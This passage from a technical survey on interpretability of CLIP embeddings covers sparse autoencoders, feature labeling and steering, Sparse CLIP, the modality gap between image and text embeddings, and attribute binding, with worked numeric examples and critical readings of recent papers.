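Suppose the encoder computes four activations for each of two photographs. With λ = 0.1 and perpendicular feature directions, the L1 penalty lowers each activation by 0.05. TopK keeps at most two features per photograph, BatchTopK keeps at most four across both, and JumpReLU uses thresholds of 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.05 for the four features.

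| Method | Animals at a waterhole | Clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| Before any limit | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| L1 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.05, 0 |
| TopK | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |

Matryoshka autoencoders instead change the dictionary, nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the embedding using only its own features. This design is meant to address two problems that get worse as dictionaries grow.

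### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, mention that in language models, separate features for algebra and geometry can replace one for mathematics. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting by testing how well a few features could predict the first letter of a word. Two features did much better than one for the letter L, but a second feature hardly helped for N. Splitting is harmless if someone finds all the pieces, but a researcher who ablates only one of them will underestimate the concept's effect.

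Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the zebra example, the loss is lower when only the zebra feature is active, so the stripes feature stays at zero. The stripes feature may still respond to tigers and shirts, so it looks like a good stripe detector even though it misses zebras. Someone who reads its activation for a zebra would wrongly conclude that the embedding has no information about the stripes, when that information is in the zebra direction. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders.

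Matryoshka training counteracts this. For example, the small dictionary might contain only the stripes and hooves features, while the full one also contains zebra. If only zebra is active, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 1, so the total loss is 1.10 after adding the full dictionary's penalty of 0.10. If stripes and hooves are active instead, both dictionaries reconstruct the photograph and the total loss is 0.28. To reach the lower loss, the stripes and hooves features have to respond to zebras too.

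*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrated the problem on artificial data with a built-in hierarchy. In an ordinary autoencoder with 20 features, the general features did not activate when their more specific ones did. Dictionary size still matters with nesting, though. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that for CLIP, medium-sized dictionaries generally best balanced matching human annotations with responding correctly when a single attribute changed.

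### Giving a feature a name

If the autoencoder works on CLIP's final embeddings, its directions lie in the same space as the text embeddings. The simplest label for a feature is the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction. Zaigrajew and colleagues label features this way, but because the method always returns a word, even when none in the vocabulary fits, they also apply a validity check. Only a small share of their features pass. Kubaty and colleagues report that a Matryoshka autoencoder's concepts for one photograph of a dog included "marley" and "petrol".

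CLIP-Dissect, a tool that Kulkarni and colleagues use, names a feature by comparing its activations on a collection of images with those images' CLIP scores for each word on a list. It chooses the word whose scores best match the pattern of activations, so the feature's direction doesn't have to lie in the text space. Suppose a feature's activations on four photographs are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. If the scores for "stripes" are 0.30, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.14, and those for "grass" are 0.29, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.13, "stripes" is the better match.

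The label still depends on the list of candidate words and on the photographs. If every striped animal in the collection stands on grass, "striped" and "grass" will fit about equally well. Chiaburu and colleagues avoid a fixed list by captioning small parts of the images that activate a feature most. A language model then proposes a common concept based on the captions and activations.

### What autoencoders find in CLIP

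*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it more strongly. By this measure, autoencoder features were much more consistent than CLIP's own neurons. Greater sparsity and wider dictionaries accounted for most of the improvement, and Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest. A large study with human participants supported the measure, but Klotz and colleagues found that it hardly distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders.

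The features also formed hierarchies that matched the way experts classify species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. This is some evidence that the general and specific features reflect real groupings. Because a label doesn't describe everything about a feature, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a score for how much a CLIP feature depends on context.

Steering tests whether a feature has the effect that its label suggests. A researcher sets the feature to a high value, decodes the result and passes it to a model that uses the embedding. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with 65,536 features from a late layer of CLIP's image encoder. They started from a blank white image, raised one feature, and had LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to process images, name the content in one word. They then compared the answer with the feature's CLIP-Dissect label. They sorted the features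 by whether the label's fit and the steering score were above or below average:

| | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly fitting label | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Well-fitting label | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of the features were above average on both label fit and steering strength. Because the cutoffs are averages, this doesn't mean that 18.8% are good in any absolute sense. Of all the features, 38.7% were above average on label fit and 43.9% on steering strength. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect 17.0% to be above average on both, which is close to the actual figure. A convincing label is therefore very weak evidence that changing the feature will change the output accordingly.

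Kulkarni and colleagues also checked which words the features covered. Of the 1,197 concepts in a standard visual list, 96.3% were the best match for at least one feature. The share was 55.3% and 72.8% for two larger lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the autoencoder's training data, and 28.0% for 20,000 common English words. These figures probably overstate the gaps, because CLIP-Dissect gives each feature only one label, so "couch" counts as missing if "sofa" always fits slightly better.

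### Adding a layer of named concepts

The concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder, which Kulkarni and colleagues introduced in December 2025, combines discovered features with requested ones. It starts from a trained autoencoder and removes the features with the lowest combined scores for label fit and steering. In the main experiment, about 30,000 of the 65,536 features remained. The program then freezes these and adds one new unit for each requested concept that they don't cover:

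x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b + D TopK(c), with c = E(x − b)

Here z and W_dec belong to the remaining features, c holds the activations of the new concept units, and E and D are the new encoder and decoder matrices. Training has three aims. First, the combined output should reconstruct the original vector, which the remaining features can no longer do as well alone. Second, the concept activations should match the zero-shot scores that another CLIP model gives the same words. Third, feeding the reconstruction back through E should produce matching scores again, so that a concept written into the vector can also be read out of it.

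These are the average scores with LLaVA, where higher is better. The steering figures come from the white-image test.

| Features | Label fit | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Removed features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Remaining features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Combined model | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the average comes from removing weak features, since the remaining ones already score 0.238 and 0.252 without the new units. Removing the lowest scores raises any average, and the remaining features were chosen partly by these same scores. The concept units are useful because they restore some of the lost reconstruction and give users concepts that the autoencoder missed. Their high score for label fit is weaker evidence, because they learned from one CLIP model's scores and were tested with a larger CLIP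 model.

### A change of basis without more dimensions

Kubaty and colleagues question whether a larger dictionary is necessary at all. Their method, described earlier, rotates CLIP's embedding so that a few coordinates can reconstruct it. The rotation matrix is

U = exp(A − Aᵀ)

where A is any square matrix. This formula always gives an orthogonal matrix, so the program can adjust A freely without stretching or collapsing the space. Training begins with all 768 coordinates and gradually reduces the number to about ten.

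A rotation that keeps every coordinate loses no information, but the resulting description isn't sparse. Kubaty and colleagues therefore compared how many active coordinates or features each method needed to reach the same reconstruction error. Their autoencoders had 6,144 features.

| Variation lost | Rotation | L1 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
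| 30% | 5.4 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 25% | 11.5 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 8.1 |

The rotation does well for a method that adds no dimensions. At the roughest setting, it needs about as many coordinates as TopK, even though picking a few coordinates from 768 conveys less information than picking as many from 6,144. Kubaty and colleagues take this as support for their view that badly chosen axes cause much of the entanglement.

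But the gap widens as the reconstruction improves. The rotation needs 1.7 times as many active coordinates as BatchTopK at 35% and 2.7 times as many at 25%, as we would expect if the embedding held more features than it has dimensions. The comparison may also favour the rotation, because its training targeted about ten active coordinates. The TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders were trained with 64 and 32, and lost their weaker activations only for the test. The preference for the rotation's concepts in the user study comes from 23 people comparing lists for eight images. Better axes seem to solve part of the problem, especially for short descriptions, but these results don't show that larger dictionaries are unnecessary.

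The rotated coordinates can also be negative, so a single axis may have unrelated meanings in its positive and negative directions.

### Why non-negative embeddings are harder to rotate

Contrastive training alone leaves the embedding's axes arbitrary (see the section on entanglement). *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes most of this arbitrariness by requiring every number in the embedding to be zero or more.

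Their argument starts from a known link between contrastive training and matrix factorisation, which approximates one table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Let A be a table with a row for every image and a column for every caption, where each entry measures how often the two occur as a pair, adjusted for how common each one is. For one form of contrastive loss, training is equivalent to minimising

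‖A − F_V F_Lᵀ‖²

The rows of F_V are image embeddings and those of F_L are text embeddings. The entries of A can't be negative, because they come from probabilities. Requiring F_V and F_L to be non-negative as well gives non-negative matrix factorisation, a much older method that tends to produce readable parts, such as the parts of a face.

Suppose a dataset has two images, a zebra and a teapot, and each occurs only with its own caption. One solution gives the zebra image and caption the vector (1, 0) and the teapot image and caption (0, 1), so matching pairs score 1 and mismatched pairs score 0. Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with the same scores. The new rule excludes this second solution because it contains a negative number, and the only change it still allows is swapping the axes.

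Requiring non-negative vectors also produces zero entries. Two ordinary vectors can have a low score because positive and negative terms cancel, as in (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. Non-negative vectors have no negative terms to cancel the positive ones, so a mismatched image and caption score zero only if they have no active features in common.

However, it can still be possible to rotate the embeddings. If the only two embeddings in the data are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), we can rotate both by 36 degrees in either direction without making any entry negative. Wang and colleagues proved that the solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the axes, if matched pairs come from the same hidden class and every hidden class has at least one example that belongs to no other class. There may be no such example for stripes if every striped animal in the data stands on grass.

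Wang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on encoders trained only on images. About 90% of the entries in each embedding were zero, and images that activated the same feature more often belonged to the same class. On 100 ImageNet classes, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for the ordinary version. They extended the theory to image-text training but left a systematic study of it to others.

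### Sparse CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to CLIP at full scale in *Sparse CLIP*. They first tried adding an autoencoder's reconstruction loss and TopK step to contrastive training, then found that two simpler changes were enough. They put a ReLU after each encoder's final linear layer and made that layer's output much wider. The link with matrix factorisation helps explain why this works but doesn't prove it, because Sparse CLIP uses CLIP's usual loss rather than the one in the exact derivation.

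Small experiments with 15 million image-text pairs showed that the ReLU and the wider output depend on each other. Adding only the ReLU reduced accuracy, while widening only the output brought no improvement and left every feature active. L1 and TopK made the embeddings sparse from the start of training and gave much lower accuracy than ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually. Qin and colleagues suggest that early sparsity leaves the model too little capacity to learn.

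They could also adjust the sparsity through the scale factor s, which multiplies CLIP's scores during training. Lowering the upper limit on s produced fewer active features, although they could not fully explain why. Accuracy fell substantially when they lowered the limit to 20.

The main experiment used ViT-L/14 models trained on 2.2 billion pairs, with about six passes through the data. The output grew from 768 to 55,296 dimensions, the most that fit in processor memory. With s capped at 50, about 365 features (0.66%) were active for a typical input. A second model, Sparse+, had a cap of 40, and 0.47% of its features were active.

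Naming the features is easier than with an autoencoder, because words activate them directly. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words and 80,000 images through Sparse+ and compared the words and images that activated each feature most strongly. Most features responded to both, and the words usually matched the images. One feature responded to photographs of dogs, dog logos and the written word "dog". Another responded to British money, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly names of cities, so a label based on the words alone would have been narrower.

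Some features changed meaning during training. Feature 40397 responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another feature responded at first to red fruits and assorted creatures, and finally to both dog roses and their hips. A label therefore applies only to one saved version of the model, and even the final features can respond to different things that often appear together.

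Qin and colleagues also used the features for steering. They connected Sparse+ to a language model and changed what the model reported seeing by suppressing one concept and raising another. Raising one or two features worked well, but raising many strongly often made the answers break down.

### Accuracy and readability

Qin and colleagues argue that readability and accuracy don't have to conflict. They compared both sparse models with a dense ViT-L/14 baseline:

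| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| Average of six classification tests, including these two | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Classifying objects inside marked boxes | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
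| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The sparse model's higher six-test average depends on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they had fooled earlier classifiers. On the other five tests, the dense model averages 76.6% and the sparse one 76.4%. Most of the fine-grained gain also comes from one test, identifying aircraft models, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.7%. Overall, the two models are about equally accurate at classification, though the sparse one is slightly less accurate on ImageNet itself.

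Retrieval got worse, and it declined more in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models concentrate on a picture's main subject, while the captions in this test often describe several. That would also explain the better results for objects inside boxes. If they are right, the embeddings are easier to read partly because they leave out some of the scene.

The sparse model's wider final layer also gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from those parameters or from sparsity. A dense model with the same number of parameters would be a fairer baseline.

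They compared readability using Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature, as measured by OpenAI's original CLIP. The comparison included two public autoencoders for CLIP, one from the Prisma toolkit and one by Daujotas.

| Features | Clarity on ImageNet | Clarity on web images | Active features per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
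| Prisma | 0.519 | 0.509 | 916 |
| Daujotas | 0.521 | 0.450 | over 10,000 |
| Sparse | 0.549 | 0.542 | 469 |
| Sparse+ | 0.559 | 0.557 | 344 |

Sparse CLIP does better on both collections, and over 85% of its features were active for at least some images, compared with 41–55% for the autoencoders. But Clarity measures how similar images are according to CLIP, which only roughly indicates whether a person can name what they share. A feature that responds to fewer images may also score higher because it covers a narrower range. The autoencoders also had different starting points. The Prisma autoencoder, for example, was built for a smaller CLIP model and trained only on ImageNet. A stricter test would use a recent Matryoshka autoencoder trained on the dense baseline, with the same data and a similar number of active features.

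Adding an autoencoder to a finished model also lowers accuracy. When the Prisma autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original embeddings, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%, a loss of 1.3 points compared with 0.9 for Sparse CLIP. Unlike Sparse CLIP, an autoencoder can be used to explain a model without replacing its embeddings. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that findings from their sparse models don't transfer directly to existing dense ones, so people who run the 2021 CLIP would have to switch models to use these features.

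## Do images and words share the same concepts inside the model?

TextSpan describes an attention head with sentences, and Zaigrajew and colleagues label an autoencoder feature with the word whose embedding is closest to it. Both methods rely on a concept having the same direction in image and text embeddings. CLIP's training doesn't guarantee this, because a photograph can score higher with its own caption than with any other even if their embeddings are far apart.

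### The modality gap

Photographs and their captions usually do lie far apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space, and named this the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between two averages:

gap = ‖average image embedding − average text embedding‖

For 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, the gap was 0.82. The largest possible distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2.

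A gap needn't affect classification. If every text embedding is the sum of a part m that depends on the label and a constant part g, the score for image x is

x·(m + g) = x·m + x·g

The second term is the same for every label or word, so it can't change which label scores highest or which word lies closest to a visual feature. The gap interferes with naming visual features only if it is more than a constant offset.

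CLIP's image and text embeddings seem to arrange the same classes differently. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) ranked the neighbours of each class, once among image embeddings and once among text embeddings, and measured how much the two orders differed. The score is 0 for identical orders and averages 0.5 for random ones. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 0.34 on a dataset with ten classes and 0.50 on one with 100. On the larger dataset, the class names closest to "tiger" therefore give almost no indication of which classes' pictures are closest to pictures of tigers. Zero-shot classification can still work because it only needs an image to be closer to the right name than to any other name.

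Schrodi and colleagues also found that two coordinates were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. When they set the coordinates that differed most between images and texts to zero, one after another, the gap closed, but accuracy dropped sharply and recovered only in part. Those coordinates evidently also carried information needed for accuracy.

### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the encoders' starting weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs to a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of vision network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce two different cones, so there is a gap before training begins.

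To test how much the starting weights matter, they trained two CLIP models on COCO. The first model's gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 after. For the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04, but the gap grew to 0.75 during training. The starting weights therefore affect the size of the gap, but training creates one even when the model starts with almost none. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a similar result from a setting without the other proposed causes, and suggests the name "contrastive gap".

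Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the difference between modalities by giving two encoders identical starting weights and training them on pairs of images made from the same handwritten digit. With the scale factor s fixed at 100, the value that CLIP reaches in training, the two encoders' outputs moved 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder an embedding came from. With s below about 11, the gap nearly vanished and the classifier did no better than chance.

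Their explanation starts from the form that the loss for one image takes when s is large:

loss ≈ s × (highest caption score − correct caption's score)

If a wrong caption scores 0.60 and the right one 0.50, the loss is about 100 × 0.10 = 10. Halving the differences between all the scores reduces the loss to about 5, though the wrong caption still scores higher. Training can therefore lower the loss on such mistakes by squeezing the scores together. If the scores bunch around a value well below 1, the captions form a tight cluster at some distance from the image, which is a modality gap.

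Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to captions that mention only some of what a photograph shows. The image doesn't determine which details its caption will include, so the model can't make matching embeddings coincide. It can then reduce the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart, and in CLIP's loss every mismatched pair consists of an image and a text. To test this, they used images of digits that varied in attributes such as colour, size and thickness, and changed how many of these attributes the captions named. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and with complete captions, training closed even a gap that was large at the start. On web photographs, captions cut to a half or a quarter of their length produced a larger gap than full captions.

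*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also lists mismatched pairs in the data and insufficient training as proposed causes. Several of these explanations are probably compatible. For example, Mager and colleagues' argument requires some pairs that the model can't match correctly, and incomplete captions produce such pairs. Their digit experiment doesn't rule out missing information as a cause, because each encoder received a differently cropped and rotated copy with its own random noise.

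Mager and colleagues also changed the loss, by swapping the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch. An image then competes against some other images as well as against wrong captions. If all the images lay close together and far from the texts, those other images would outscore the right caption, so the model can no longer reduce its loss by separating the modalities. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO with the following results:

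| Training | Gap | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |
| Usual loss, s lowered to 1.4 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |

The model with the smallest gap was by far the worst classifier, so gap size is a poor measure of how well a model connects images and words. The first two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because s started at 100 in one and 50 in the other.

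### Separate features for images and texts

A gap between averages doesn't show whether individual concepts have a common direction. For that, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on image and text embeddings together. They used 600,000 embeddings from each of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2) and gave every feature a modality score:

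average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on texts)

A feature whose activation averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on texts scores 0.9. A shared feature would score about 0.5, but most features in all four models scored close to 0 or 1. Those features accounted for almost all of the activation.

This does not appear to be an accident of training. Autoencoders often learn different features from different random seeds, and across five seeds the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16. But the similarity was 0.92 among the 512 features, out of 4,096, that accounted for about 99% of the activation. The unstable features were rare ones, such as a feature for yaks.

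Many features that activated for only one modality nevertheless had directions that hardly distinguished images from texts. The autoencoder's cutoff can explain this. For example, photographs of dogs might score 0.30 along a "dog" direction and captions about dogs 0.22. Most images and captions are unrelated to dogs and score near zero, so the direction barely separates the two modalities. But if the cutoff is 0.25, only photographs activate the feature. Labeling it "photographs only" would then describe the autoencoder's cutoff more than CLIP's geometry.

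If images and texts activate different features, their scores have to come from pairs of features. Let zᵢ be the activation of feature i for an image, wⱼ that of feature j for a caption, and dᵢ and dⱼ the features' directions. The score of the two reconstructions is

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ wⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)

Papadimitriou and colleagues measure how strongly an image feature and a text feature are connected by multiplying their activations by the similarity of their directions, then averaging over matching image-caption pairs. They call the result the bridge score. If an image feature for surfboards has activation 0.6, a text feature for surfing has activation 0.5, and their directions have a similarity of 0.4, that pair contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the average. They found, for example, that a surfboard feature connects to a cluster of related text features. Because the score uses only matching pairs,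 two features that are active for nearly every input can get a high score without helping to distinguish one caption from another.

### The equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing the autoencoder. They assume that a concept which images and texts truly share has the same energy in both, where energy is the average squared activation. For feature k,

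average of zₖ² over images = average of zₖ² over texts

They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. It doesn't apply to features that belong to one modality, such as bad cropping in photographs.

To favour solutions that satisfy it, they add an alignment term to the autoencoder's loss:

L = reconstruction loss − β × average(zᵢ·wᵢ)

Here zᵢ and wᵢ are the full lists of activations for image i and its caption, each scaled to length 1, and β is about 0.0001. If the dictionary has one zebra feature for photographs and another for captions, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their dot product is 0. If both inputs activate a single zebra feature, the dot product is 1 and the loss is slightly lower. This term encourages more than the assumption requires, since two features can have equal average energy without being active for the same pairs.

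Such a term might create shared features where none exist. Dhimoïla and colleagues checked this on artificial embeddings built from known features, 20 of them active at a time. They compared the learned features with the true ones by their directions and by the inputs that activated them. The second comparison gives the matching accuracy:

| | Ordinary autoencoder | Aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
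| Shared concepts have one direction | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Shared concepts have different directions | about 0.82 | about 0.82 |

Alignment nearly doubled the accuracy, to 0.52, when the assumption held, and did not reduce it when the assumption failed. But an accuracy of 0.52, even in a setting designed to suit the method, means the aligned autoencoder's features are only a rough guide to the true ones.

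They then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million embeddings from each of six dual encoders. Both kinds reconstructed the embeddings almost equally well. The largest difference was for CLIP ViT-B/32, where the share of variation explained fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. The table gives two other measures. The alignment ratio compares how much shared and single-modality features contribute to the match between images and captions. A value above 1 means shared features contribute more. The loss of recall is the drop in successful image-text searches after removing the single-modality features.

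| Model | Alignment ratio, ordinary | Alignment ratio, aligned | Loss of recall, ordinary | Loss of recall, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

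The ratio rose by more than an order of magnitude only in CLIP ViT-B/32, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe an increase of that size across models. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. Some increase was to be expected because the alignment term directly rewards features active for both an image and its caption.

The removal test is better evidence, because the training didn't optimise recall. For five of the six models, search worked almost as well without the single-modality features, which supports the conclusion that shared features carry the alignment. The exception is CLIP ViT-B/32, where removing the single-modality features caused a loss of 0.125, which is too large to call them irrelevant.

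### Removing the single-modality features

In the aligned dictionaries, most features were shared and moderately active. A few single-modality features had very high energy and acted almost as constants, one set for images and another for texts. Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the modality gap to the single-modality features as a group. When they set these features to zero and rebuilt the embeddings from the rest, the image and text embeddings merged into one region.

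Moving the two averages together, as Liang and colleagues did, doesn't achieve this. Images still vary in ways that texts don't, such as how well they are cropped, so the two clouds have different shapes even when their centres coincide.

Removing the modality-specific parts of embeddings can leave the ranking of captions intact. For example, an image embedding might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a caption embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the first number is shared, the second is specific to images and the third to texts. Their score is 0.36, all of it from the shared number, so deleting the other two doesn't change it. Dhimoïla and colleagues proved a general version that requires the modality-specific parts to be orthogonal, a condition that real embeddings meet only approximately.

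The shared features also make it easier to edit an image embedding with words. To turn a ruby into a sapphire, one can add the text embedding for "blue" to the ruby's image embedding and subtract the one for "red". But this also brings in features that only texts have, so the result doesn't resemble the embedding of any real image. Using only the shared part of the edit kept the results closer to real image embeddings in all six models, without reducing search accuracy on a fashion dataset.

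All these results concern the autoencoders' reconstructions, which leave out 12–26% of the variation in the embeddings. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because two dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well even if one has separate zebra features for photographs and captions and the other has a single feature for both. Reconstruction quality therefore isn't enough to choose between them, but the removal test favours the single feature. A word is then a reasonable label for a shared feature, but the word nearest to an image-only feature may be unrelated to it.

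### A red cube and a blue sphere

An image and a caption can share the concepts "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" and still differ in meaning. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same four concepts but differ in binding, the information about which attribute belongs to which object.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on three sets of computer-generated pictures with two objects each. CLEVR shows coloured shapes and PUG:SPAR shows animals. In PUG:SPAR, an object's attribute can be predicted from its position, so the researchers made PUG:SPARE, a version without this shortcut. When CLIP had to choose between a picture's correct caption and one with the two objects' attributes swapped, it did little better than guessing.

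They then looked for the missing information in each modality separately. For every object, they trained a linear probe to predict its attribute, such as the colour of the cube, from either the image embedding or the text embedding alone. These probes were nearly perfect. The last column of the table shows the effect of a repair described below.

| Dataset | Probe on images | Probe on texts | CLIP picks the right caption | After repair |
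|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

The paper compares the probes with random guessing among all the attributes, which is right 12% or 25% of the time. This baseline is too low, because a probe that detects red and blue but can't tell which belongs to the cube is already right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also ran a stricter control, in which they trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present. Probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. The image result is therefore convincing, but the text result is less so.

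A visual search test adds further evidence for images. The pictures contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere, which was unusual only in its combination of colour and shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification with captions performed at chance.

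The repair adds a matrix A to the image-text score:

f(x)ᵀ A g(y)

CLIP stays unchanged. Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which gives the original score, and adjusts A so that the right caption outscores the swapped one. The improvement to 94–97% shows that much of the binding information was already in the image and text embeddings, but along different directions. The weights of the image probes and the text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20 before the repair, and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

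The gains were smaller on real photographs. With A trained on web captions, accuracy on the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, a test of compositional understanding, rose from 62% to 68%. The repaired model was also slightly worse at classifying single objects.

### Why the two encoders disagree

In a May 2026 paper, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the same three researchers (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh) found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. On PUG:SPARE, such sums explained 84% of the variation in image embeddings, compared with 53% for an untrained network. The researchers could also edit a scene's embedding by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's.

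An object's vector contains information beyond the sum of its concept vectors. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average vector for each concept from the image embeddings, probes could barely detect the concepts but still identified the objects with 85% accuracy. Subtracting the object vectors reduced that accuracy to 1%.

They then trained a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects and their properties. On scenes with combinations the network hadn't trained on, the predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but for image encoders they never identified the right objects more than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have no simple rule for combining "red" and "cube" into "red cube". If each encoder handles every combination separately, there is little reason to expect the image and text encoders to agree on one that was rare in training.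 This also casts some doubt on whether the matrix repair works for new combinations, which its tests with artificial pictures weren't designed to measure.

A suitable rule exists, though. Adding concept vectors can't work, because red + cube + blue + sphere is the same sum in either arrangement. Multiplying them entry by entry can. Take red as (1, 2), blue as (2, 1), cube as (1, 3) and sphere as (3, 1):

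- Red cube and blue sphere: (1, 6) + (6, 1) = (7, 7)
- Blue cube and red sphere: (2, 3) + (3, 2) = (5, 5)

Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes. The encoders that recognised unseen objects followed a multiplicative rule of this general kind. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects in training grew from 30% to 40%. So the dual-encoder design doesn't prevent binding, although these scenes are much simpler than web photographs.

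### What a list of concepts leaves out

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much uncertainty remains about which objects are in a picture when only their features are listed. Their pictures contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. A complete list of the colours and shapes present still left about 33 bits of uncertainty, or roughly eight billion possibilities.

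They then tested how much of the information about the objects they could recover from DINOv2, the image-only encoder. A linear probe recovered 14% from the class token and a deep network recovered 49%, while a probe that could choose among the patch tokens recovered 92%. The patches therefore still held nearly all the information, but the class token, the single vector that summarises the image, had lost about half of it. Almost all of the linear probe's 14% came from detecting which colours and shapes were present. Once Huang and colleagues accounted for that, the probe recovered less than 1% of the remaining information. So the success of linear probes on two-object scenes doesn't extend to crowded ones, at least in DINOv2.

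Comparing words directly with patches avoids the summary vector but has its own binding errors. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) reports that an attribute word often matches patches of the wrong object and adjusts the word embeddings to correct this. In a table comparing patches with words, a patch that scores high for "red" may therefore belong to an object that isn't red.

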